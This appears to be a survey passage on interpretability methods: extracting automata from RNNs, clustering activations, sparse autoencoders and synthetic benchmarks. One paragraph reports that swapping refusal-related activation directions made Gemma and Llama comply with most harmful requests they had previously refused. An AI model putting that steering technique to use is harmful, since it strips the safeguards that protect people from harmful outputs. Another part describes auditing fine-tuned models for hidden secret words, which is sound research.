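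If two hidden states in one cluster go to different clusters on the same symbol, the cluster is not a state in Kolen's sense. The standard procedures hide this inconsistency because they return a deterministic automaton either way. Wang and colleagues kept only the most frequent transition and discarded the rest, while Omlin and Giles followed only the first hidden state to enter each box. Reporting how many transitions the procedure discarded would be an easy check.

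### Correcting the clusters with queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's outputs to decide where to draw the boundaries. It applies L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language, and running the network on the string gives the answer. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is completely right and, if not, returns a string on which it fails. Nobody can check infinitely many strings, so the paper approximates the answer to equivalence queries.

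To do so, they built a second automaton by dividing up the hidden states. At first, all hidden states belong to one region. The program explores both automata side by side until it finds a string they classify differently, and then runs the network on that string. If the automaton from L\* is wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the automaton from the hidden states is wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two. For example, in the odd-even network, the strings 0 and 1 lead to the nearby hidden states (0, 0) and (1, 0). The network classifies the strings differently, so the program would separate the states however close they are.

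The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, in less than two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also generated 54 small random automata, with varying numbers of states and symbols, and trained a network on each. The method recovered the exact automaton in 36 cases. Omlin and Giles's approach, which here divided each neuron's range into two intervals, did not finish within 1,000 seconds on comparable networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

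The most revealing case was balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, as in "(a(b))". Weiss and colleagues gave k-means up to 100 clusters, and its best automata were almost right up to three levels of nesting. Their own method reached eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. It also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

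They found similar errors in a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method could not extract a good automaton for this network within 400 seconds, and k-means returned an automaton that rejected every string. Researchers would have missed the network's errors if they had compared an extracted rule only with the task rule, or only on the usual test set.

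Querying the network addresses Kolen's worry about the observer quite well. The final automaton has separate states only where the network treats actual strings differently, so an arbitrary division of the hidden states cannot add spurious ones. The method still assumes that a finite automaton is the right kind of description. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, and L\* produced a series of automata that were each correct to one level deeper than the last. Even when the two automata agree, they may not match the network.

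The final automaton also describes the network's input-output function, because L\* builds it from the network's outputs and uses the hidden states only to find counterexamples. Two networks with different mechanisms but the same outputs would yield the same automaton. The method is therefore more reliable than clustering, but it does not read the rule directly from the activations, which was part of clustering's appeal.

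### Planted clusters in a feedforward network

Most networks that researchers now want to understand do not pass a single hidden state from symbol to symbol. A feedforward network, where each layer feeds the next, has no table of transitions to read, and a cluster can supply at most the condition in a rule of the form "if the input is of this kind, do that".

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) planted rules of this form in data whose inputs came from several well-separated clusters. Some coordinates of an input showed which cluster it belonged to, and others determined the answer. Each cluster had its own direction in the second set of coordinates and its own formula. For example, the answer might be the sine of the input's position along one direction in the first cluster, and a cubic function of its position along another direction in the second.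 The network received only inputs and answers, not cluster labels.

After training, the researchers described each input by the relative contributions of the first-layer neurons that were active on it, and ran k-means on these descriptions. They then fitted a separate predictor to each group, using features taken from the network's first-layer weights. One of the methods they used for the predictors learns which directions in the input matter. The separate predictors were consistently more accurate than a single predictor for all inputs, and came close to the accuracy of predictors fitted with the true cluster labels. These results held with up to 50 planted clusters.

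This is indirect but fairly strong evidence that k-means recovered most of the planted groups. Conditions were favourable because the researchers gave k-means the true number of clusters, and the clusters were already well separated in the inputs. The groups also supplied only the first half of each rule, while the direction and formula that make up the second half came from the network's weights and the newly fitted predictors.

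Individual neurons only partly reflected the planted clusters. In a network with 25 clusters and ReLU neurons, about 16% of the active neurons had weights that closely matched one cluster's position and direction, and about two thirds of those responded mainly to inputs from that cluster. In a different setup with 50 clusters, 22% of active neurons matched a cluster, and nearly all of them responded mainly to it. Many neurons therefore contributed to more than one rule, and Abedsoltan and colleagues could use the clusters without assigning every neuron to a cluster.

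### Clustering the activations of a language model

Language models have no planted clusters, so a researcher can only check whether the groups make sense and affect the output. In 2026 a researcher tried clustering on about 25 million activations from one middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Each activation belonged to one token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. K-means first divided a sample of a million activations into 64 groups, then repeatedly split each group in two until there were 2,048.

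Many groups were easy to describe, such as place names, drug codes or verbs. A group of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones. Three of the smallest groups contained the word "in", one after a verb, one in medical texts and one at the start of a sentence. Other splits made little sense. For example, when the verb group divided, forms of "to be" ended up in both parts.

To measure coherence, the researcher showed another language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single group and the other from 20 different groups, and asked it to pick the set that belonged together. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right about 97% of the time with these groups, and about 79% of the time when latents from a sparse autoencoder replaced them.

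The researcher pointed out that the comparison favours the clusters. Each of the 64 large groups had about 161,000 snippets, and the test used the 20 closest to the centre, roughly the top 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 latents with about 39 snippets each, so the best 20 for each latent were about half of its snippets and included weak examples. The 97% probably describes the centres of the groups better than their typical members.

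The researcher also replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with the centre of a chosen group, adjusted to be as far from the overall average as the original activation. The model normally continued "import java" with the name of a Java package. When the replacement was the centre of a group of "org" tokens, the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". Another prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was", and substituting the centre of a group of full stops made the model begin a new sentence.

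These are only two examples, but they show that the centres carry information the model can use. Because the intervention replaced nearly everything the activation contained, they don't show which part of a centre matters. A typical activation from an "org" token might well have had the same effect.

### Exemplar Partitioning

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses leader clustering, which does not fix the number of groups in advance. The program takes the activations one at a time. If an activation is within a set distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's group. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new group. Exemplars never move, and the process stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new group.

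Rumbelow chose fixed exemplars because moving averages drifted towards the average of all the data and absorbed most of the activations into a few enormous groups. Before measuring distance, her program subtracts a common offset from every activation and scales the result to length 1, so that only direction affects the distance. It sets the distance threshold from the data. At the setting p₁, for example, about 1% of sampled pairs of activations are closer together than the threshold.

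The result depends on the order of the data. Suppose the activations are the numbers 0, 1 and 2.1, and the threshold is 1.2. If 0 comes first, 1 joins it and 2.1 starts a second group. If 1 comes first, the other two join it in a single group. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same text in five different orders and matched up their groups. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the average directions of matched groups was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of groups that her stability measure ranked highest, and 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. The measure combines a group's size with how closely its members agree, so a researcher can use it to identify doubtful groups without repeating the process. Similarly, the results of sparse autoencoders depend on their random starting points.

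Rumbelow tested the groups on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept she used 144 labelled texts to choose the best group, then measured how well that group separated new texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 5,796 groups from Google's Gemma-2-2B model, the mean score was 0.937 when each group was represented by the average of its members, and 0.832 when it was represented by its exemplar. The best result for a sparse autoencoder under the same selection rule was 0.911, and a classifier trained on labelled activations scored 0.946.

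A classifier that only looked at which words a text contained scored 0.931. Much of the benchmark can therefore be solved by recognising typical words, which clusters of token activations would also be expected to capture. The result is good evidence that Rumbelow's method can find concepts with little data, since it used about a thousandth as many tokens as the autoencoder's training. The result is weaker evidence that the clusters correspond to features the network uses.

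A test with planted secrets came closer to addressing that question. Other researchers had fine-tuned 21 copies of a Gemma model to hint at a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for groups that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original, and listed the words closest to each group's average. For 17 of the 21 models, at least one such group had the secret among its top four words. For two more, the method found related words, such as "novels" for "book". It found nothing for the last two, whose secrets were "rock" and "salt".

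Someone who did not know the secret would still have had to choose which group to trust. When Rumbelow considered only the two groups with the largest excess of activations from the fine-tuned model, the secret was among the top four words for 13 of the 21.

### Why clusters capture combinations

Clustering has a limit that better algorithms cannot remove. Ten independent on-off features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If each feature adds its own direction to the activation, ten directions describe all of these combinations, but a method that assigns every activation to one group needs 1,024 groups. Each group then represents a combination of features, and the first feature is split across the 512 groups in which it is on.

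Using fewer clusters does not isolate the features either. If the ten features are equally strong, perpendicular to each other and each on half the time, splitting the activations by whether one feature is on removes only a tenth of the total squared distance. Splitting on any of the other nine would remove the same amount, so there is no reason to prefer one. If the features differ in strength, the first splits follow the strongest features, and the weak ones appear only after many more splits.

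If two clusters differ only in the first feature, subtracting one centre from the other still recovers that feature's direction. But this step is decomposition rather than clustering, and it requires the researcher to know which clusters to compare and the data to contain both combinations of features.

Rare features make clustering easier. If each of ten features is on in 1% of inputs, about 90% of inputs have none, about 9% have exactly one, and only about 0.4% have two or more. Eleven clusters would cover nearly all inputs, and ten of them would each match one feature. This advantage disappears when a layer represents many features. With 1,000 features that are each on 1% of the time, an average input has ten of them, and the same combination hardly ever appears twice.

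Rumbelow acknowledges the same limit. Suppose the activation for a colour word depends strongly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence and least on the word's grammatical role. A coarse division gives one group per colour. A finer one gives French red, English red, French blue and so on. A still finer one splits each of these by grammatical role, but no level puts all the activations from French sentences in one group.

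She demonstrated this with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which contain a number, a background colour in brackets and a final colour. There were three colours, and the two in a prompt always differed, giving six ordered pairs. With a coarse threshold, the final token's activations formed three groups, one for each final colour, and with a finer threshold they formed six, one for each pair. The activations did not group by background colour alone at any setting.

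### Measuring agreement with the adjusted Rand index

When the true groups are known, researchers often score a clustering with the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two groupings agree about putting them together. Most pairs are apart in both groupings whenever there are many groups, so simply counting agreements gives flattering results. The adjusted index corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

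adjusted Rand index = (T − E) / (M − E)

Here T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, and M is the average of the two groupings' separate counts of pairs that are together. E is the value of T expected by chance, which is the product of those two counts divided by the total number of pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The two small networks for "yes if A and B, or if C" provide an example. One has two middle neurons and the other has one, and they give the same answer to all eight inputs. Clustering their middle-layer activations perfectly gives four groups in each case:

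| Network | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two middle neurons | none, A, B | AB | C, AC, BC | ABC |
| One middle neuron | none, A, B | AB, C | AC, BC | ABC |

Eight inputs make 28 pairs. The clustering puts 6 pairs in the same cluster in the first network and 5 in the second, and 4 pairs are together in both. So T = 4, M = 5.5 and E = 6 × 5 / 28, or about 1.07, which makes the index (4 − 1.07) / (5.5 − 1.07), or about 0.66. The two clusterings agree on 25 of the 28 pairs, so counting agreements would have given 0.89. The clustering makes no errors in either network, and the index is below 1 only because the networks work differently.

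A score therefore depends on which labels the researcher treats as correct. Rumbelow's three colour groups scored 1 against the final colour but 0.57 against the six colour pairs. The formula also gives 0.57 for 300 prompts split evenly among the six pairs, with two whole pairs in each group. A clustering with seven groups scored 0.99 against the pairs and 0.56 against the final colour.

The ten on-off features are an extreme case. A clustering that perfectly recovers all 1,024 combinations has an index of only about 0.002 when scored against the first feature alone, even though every cluster is uniform in that feature. This is because the index falls when a clustering separates inputs that share the feature. A low score may therefore mean that the method failed, or that it found a finer grouping than the one the researcher planted.

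### From groups to rules

Even a perfect clustering does not give the rule. Both small networks answer "no" for one of their four clusters and "yes" for the other three. Listing each cluster with its answer produces a look-up table that reproduces the network's behaviour on all eight inputs. To turn this table into "(A and B) or C", someone has to work out which conditions put an input into each cluster, and notice that one short description covers all three "yes" clusters. With ten features, the table could have 1,024 rows.

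Automaton extraction comes closer to recovering rules than clustering alone because it also records how inputs move the network from one cluster to another. For example, "in the odd state, a 1 leads to the even state" is a rule. Clustering one layer of a language model records no such transitions, and the names people give the clusters can suggest rules that the network does not follow.

Rumbelow's results on harmful requests show how this can happen. She clustered the final activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts in the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the layers with the best separation, 99% of Gemma's harmful prompts and all of Llama's fell into groups that contained only harmful prompts. However, the models did not always follow the rule these groups suggest, "if the activation is in a harmful group, refuse". Gemma complied with 34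 of the harmful prompts, 32 of which were in purely harmful groups. Llama complied with 78, of which 75 were in such groups.

Rumbelow also intervened on the groups by removing the part of the activation that lay along the average directions of the harmful groups and adding the corresponding part from the harmless groups. After this swap at layer 14, Gemma complied with 88% of 32 harmful requests and Llama with 91%. Both had previously refused all 32. Removing the harmful part alone had no effect on Gemma and raised Llama's compliance to 34%. In the layers where the groups separated harmful from harmless prompts most cleanly, the full swap raised compliance to only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama.

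## Sparse decomposition: splitting activations into features

Clustering can need 1,024 clusters to represent ten independent on-off features, one for each combination, but a method that describes each activation as a sum of directions needs only ten directions. Those directions are hard to find when nobody knows which features are present in which input. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which assumes that each input contains only a few of the many features a layer can represent.

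### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into a list of strengths f, one for each latent (an entry in the SAE's dictionary). The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc holds the weights for reading one latent, and each column of W_dec is that latent's direction in activation space. The two b terms are constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss:

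loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by λ. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

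For example, suppose an SAE for the three features at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock uses those directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with the constants set to zero. Its latents are then the clock-face readings after the ReLU. These are exact when only one feature is present, but when the features at 12 and 4 are both present with strength 1, their latents are only 0.5 each. The reconstruction then points in the right direction but has half the right length, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

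The L1 penalty also makes latents weaker than the features they represent. For a single feature with strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent settles at 0.9. Partly for this reason, newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways:

- **TopK** keeps the k strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so the number per input varies around an average of k.
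- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs contain nested dictionaries, such as the first 128 latents and the first 512, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own.
- **Matching pursuit** picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

Some latents are never active on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many of these "dead" latents to a large constant offset in the activations. Suppose one number in every activation is about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 for that number starts at about 10 on every input, so it is always on. With a weight of −0.01, it starts at about −10 and is always off, and training cannot adjust the encoder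 weights of a latent that is always off. In the paper's experiments with identical settings, almost no latents were dead for the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting the average activation from each activation reduced the share of AlphaFold3 latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

### Planting features and scoring their recovery

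Synthetic activations follow the same equation as the decoder. Each is a sum of a few planted directions, each multiplied by a random strength. The SAE receives only the sums. Researchers first check how well it reconstructs them, usually with explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Researchers can calculate this score for any network because it doesn't require knowing the planted features.

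Recovery scores compare the SAE with the planted dictionary. For the simplest score, researchers match each planted direction to the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. This similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then report the average similarity across the planted directions, or count how many have a match above a threshold such as 0.8.

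This score lets one latent count for several features. Suppose two planted directions are perpendicular, one latent points halfway between them, and a second latent is perpendicular to both. The halfway latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature, so the average is 0.71 even though the SAE has not separated the two features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing latents and features one to one, using the pairing with the highest total cosine, and averaging the cosines of the pairs. In this example, the MCC is (0.71 + 0) / 2, or about 0.35.

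A latent can also point in the right direction but come on at the wrong times. F1 measures the timing by combining precision, the share of a latent's activity that is correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is on in 100 of 10,000 samples, and a latent is on in 80 of those and 40 others, the latent's precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a latent that never came on would have 99% accuracy.

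### Good reconstruction without recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 planted features. TopK recovered nearly all of them, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none, and Matryoshka also failed. The conditions were favourable. Each feature was active in 0.625% of samples, independently of the others, so the average sample contained 20 features, and every SAE had the correct target of 20 active latents. The three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance.

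A rough calculation suggests that random directions, with no planted features among them, could nearly match that figure. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation have an average cosine with it of about 0.28. If we add unit vectors in these 20 directions, the parts that point along the activation sum to 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. The remaining parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, leaving a length of about 4.3. Scaled to the right size, the sum accounts for 5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²), or about 63% of the activation's squared length.

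The researchers suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every sample rules out alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation. TopK's success is somewhat surprising, because the number of features per sample typically varied by four or five either way, which should have suited BatchTopK's flexible limit better.

In a second test, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. The most common were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is expected from the loss, because missing a feature that occurs once in 100,000 samples adds about 6,000 times less to the average error than missing one that occurs once in 16.

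### Composed features

The planted features in these tests occurred independently. When features tend to occur together, the correct dictionary may not even have the lowest loss.

Suppose an input contains the features "red" and "circle", each with strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If each feature has its own latent, the strengths add up to 2. The two features sum to a vector of length √2, or about 1.41, so a single "red circle" latent pointing along that vector could reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of only 1.41. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the combined latent. A limit on the number of active latents does too, because the combined latent replaces two latents with one.

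If "red" and "circle" also occur separately, the SAE still needs a latent for each, but a large dictionary has room for both and for a "red circle" latent. Eight latents would be enough to describe every combination of five colours and three shapes, but 15 latents, one for each combination, would give a sparser description. The SAE would then have the same weakness as clustering.

The effect can occur without spare latents. For example, activations might lie in a plane, with red to the right, blue to the left, circle at the top and square at the bottom. Every input has one colour and one shape, with independent random strengths between 0 and 1, and the SAE has four latents. If the latents match the features, their strengths add up to 1 on average. If they point along the diagonals, their strengths add up to √2 times the larger of the input's two feature strengths. That larger strength averages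 two thirds, so the total averages about 0.94. The diagonals therefore have a slightly lower sparsity penalty, and in experiments most SAEs trained on activations of this kind learned them. If more than about 22% of the inputs have only a colour or only a shape, the latents that match the features have the lower penalty.

One critic of the experiment replied that the diagonals were a legitimate answer, because nothing in the activations marks the colour and shape axes as the intended ones. This is right if colour and shape always have equal strength, since every activation then lies on a diagonal. It is less convincing if their strengths are independent, because the activations then contain evidence for the intended axes that the L1 penalty doesn't use. The strength of the colour gives no information about the strength of the shape, whereas a high value along one diagonal limits the value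 along the other.

### Feature absorption

Another failure affects general features that have special cases. Every poodle is a dog, so the activation for a poodle might be the sum of a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction. In a faithful dictionary, both latents are active, with a total strength of 2. In another dictionary, the "poodle" latent points along the sum of both directions and has a strength of 1.41, while the "dog" latent stays off. This reconstructs the activation perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty, but the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

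If 10% of inputs contain a dog and 1% a poodle, the average penalty falls from 0.110 to about 0.104 (before multiplying by λ). The SAE only has to change the direction of one existing latent. The "dog" latent then does not fire on a tenth of dogs, which lowers its F1 only to 0.95. But if common breeds that make up 80% of dogs each have their own latent, the "dog" latent fires on only the remaining 20%, and its F1 is 0.33.

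Absorption creates false exceptions in the rules recovered from latents. A network might follow the rule "if there is a dog, expect barking". Someone who read the rule from the latents would find a "dog" latent that does not activate for poodles, and might conclude that the network treats poodles differently.

*A is for Absorption*, which identified the problem, says that it probably affects many kinds of features and that other SAE designs probably would not reduce it. Matryoshka SAEs are a possible exception. If the "dog" latent is among the first 128 and the "poodle" latent is not, the smallest dictionary, which contains only those 128, has to describe poodles without a "poodle" latent. Its squared error for a poodle is 2 with the "dog" latent off and 1 with it on at full strength, which favors keeping that latent on during training. *SAEBench* (2025) lists both absorption and composed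 features as known problems with using sparsity as a stand-in for quality.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such relationships into their benchmark of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each feature has up to four children. A child can be on only when its parent is on and its siblings are off, and its strength rises and falls with its parent's. Weak random correlations link features more generally. On average, 34 features are on in each sample.

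They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor F1 and MCC scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly to each other, between these two. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.

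For comparison, linear classifiers trained on the same activations with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to tell when each of these features was on, but the SAEs failed to extract some of it.

Matching pursuit is the clearest case of better reconstruction with worse recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs, as expected, but rose for matching pursuit, while its MCC and F1 fell. Matching pursuit selects each latent to fit the remaining error, so it can use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error without identifying the features that are present.

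The ranking of designs is less certain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a run on SynthSAEBench, with these results:

| Design | Average cosine with nearest latent, 20 active latents | Average cosine, 100 active latents | Explained variance, 20 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 90% | 95% |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 84% | 89% |
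| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 80% | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 77% | 84% |

Matryoshka came last in recovery here, although it came first in the earlier comparison. The two teams used different recovery scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka training to reduce dead latents, so the results do not directly contradict each other. They do show that a design's name is a poor guide to its performance. In this table, designs that reconstructed better also tended to recover more, but designs with similar reconstruction could still differ widely in recovery. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explained almost the same share of the variance, but their average cosines were 0.64 and 0.49.

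In a later experiment, described in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's creators ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop in which it proposed changes to the SAE, tested them and wrote up the results. Within about two days, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the classifiers trained with labels. Another researcher tried the same approach and reported an F1 of 0.989. One of Claude's changes, adapted from a 2010 paper, was an encoder that refines its first estimate over several steps. Beyond three steps, explained variance kept rising, but the latents matched the planted features less well.

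MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The highest possible score at this size is probably not much above 0.87, the score of a 4,096-latent decoder trained on the true feature strengths. SAEs can therefore recover most of a fairly complicated planted structure when someone can measure recovery and adjust the design to improve it. The researcher suspected that some gains were specific to this synthetic dataset. Results on language models were mixed, and one setting that helped on the benchmark seemed to fail on language models.

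### Partly random autoencoders on a language model

The second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines real activations. The researchers asked whether the usual indirect scores would fall if they prevented an SAE from learning properly. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In one, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed.
- In another, the encoder weights were random and stayed fixed.
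- In the third, the decoder directions started at random and could move, but only as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They tested reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from example texts, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. For probing, they picked the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as a person's profession, and measured how accurately it identified the concept in new texts, where guessing would score 0.50. For editing, they replaced some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

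The table shows the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

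The version kept near its random start scored 0.88 for interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

No single handicapped version matched the trained SAE on every score, so the paper's conclusion that these versions match trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best version for each score. Across several models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

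The strongest competitor was also less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The researchers calculated that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. This rules out close alignment, but partial alignment might be enough to pass these tests. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible cosine with a feature to about 0.3, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still fairly close to the trained SAE's scores.

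The experiment shows that good probing and editing scores are weak evidence that individual latents point along real features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs failed to find any. The handicapped versions of TopK also scored nearly as well as the trained one, and the researchers infer that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the simple setup. But if these scores barely distinguish learned directions from random ones, we can't use them to tell whether TopK found the real features.

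### Networks trained on planted grammars

Synthetic activations don't come from a network that computes anything. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, studied learned rules more directly by training small transformers on three artificial languages and then training SAEs on the activations between the transformers' two blocks. The languages were correctly matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands, and a simple fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings the transformers produced were grammatical.

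An expression in the arithmetic language is complete when a counter of the expressions still needed reaches 0. The counter starts at 1. A digit lowers it by one, an operator with one operand leaves it unchanged, an operator with two operands raises it by one, and an operator with three raises it by two. For example, over the sequence "plus, negative, 3", the counter rises from 1 to 2, stays at 2, and returns to 1.

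Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when this counter was 1. For the bracket language, they found latents that were active when the number of open brackets exceeded a threshold, and others whose value at a closing bracket depended on their value at the matching opening bracket. For English, they found a latent for each part of speech. The SAEs found these latents without any information about the grammars, but the latents capture only parts of the rules. For example, the latent that detects "one more expression needed" identifies only one value of the counter and doesn't describe how each symbol changes the count.

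Success also depended heavily on the settings. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents, while TopK SAEs usually did better. The researchers also replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how often the output was still grammatical. For arithmetic, TopK SAEs without normalisation produced grammatical output 99.88% of the time on average. The average was 0% when the researchers rescaled both the inputs and the reconstructions to a standard size. No setting was best for all three languages.

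More seriously, changing the latents had no noticeable effect. Menon and colleagues gave the arithmetic network unfinished expressions and held the counter latent at zero, at its highest value or at the negative of that value. If the network used this latent to decide when to stop, it should have written too many or too few expressions. In all four examples they show, it wrote the right number, whether the expression needed one more part or eight. Holding the adjective latent at different values didn't noticeably change the mix of words in the English network's output either.

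The network must track the count somehow, since its expressions are nearly always valid. Other latents might carry the same information, or the second block might recompute the count from earlier symbols. The network may therefore still have a counter, but the experiment shows that a latent can match a variable in the task rule perfectly without controlling the behaviour the rule describes. Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards latents for affecting the output. They report that this often produced latents with understandable effects, and present it as a proof of concept.

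### Looking for subspaces instead of directions

A counter or a colour is a variable that takes one of several values, and an SAE tends to give each value a separate latent. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) looks for the variables themselves. It assumes that features come in groups and that only one feature in a group can be present at a time. All possible previous words, for example, form one group. Features in the same group can therefore share a few dimensions without interfering. Features from different groups do occur together, so training should favour keeping the groups perpendicular to avoid interference. Each group would then have its own subspace, a set of dimensions separate from the others.

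Their method looks for a way to rotate the activation space and divide it into blocks of dimensions:

1. Start with a rotation and many small blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller on average, and repeat from step 2.
4. From time to time, merge two blocks if the values in one still reveal much about the values in the other.

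The distances shrink when each block contains a whole group, because the points in a block then lie along a few lines, one for each feature in the group. If a block mixes features from two groups, the points spread out over combinations of those features. In the coloured shapes example, the activations fill a square when colour and shape have independent strengths. The square's diagonal is 41% longer than its side, so neighbours are 41% further apart on average when the points are projected onto a diagonal. Minimising neighbour distance therefore favours the colour and shape axes, while an SAE's L1 penalty favours the diagonals.

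Huang and Hahn tested the method on small networks that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise. The network learned to place the groups in perpendicular subspaces without being explicitly trained to. The method found an almost perfect division into two blocks of six dimensions using only the activations. It also came close to the correct answer with other numbers of groups and features. All of these networks fitted the method's assumptions, so the tests don't show what happens when groups overlap.

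For a harder test, Huang and Hahn used GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had worked out how the model performs certain tasks, including one that depends on knowing the previous word. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from a different input, and measured how much the output changed. If a block corresponds to a variable, nearly all of the effect should come from that block. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all of it. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

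Huang and Hahn's method scored an average of 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for blocks built from clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for random blocks. But on the simplest version of the measure, which doesn't adjust for block size, the SAE-based blocks did better in two of the five tests. The 0.71 is also probably somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn report results from the settings that worked best on these same tests.

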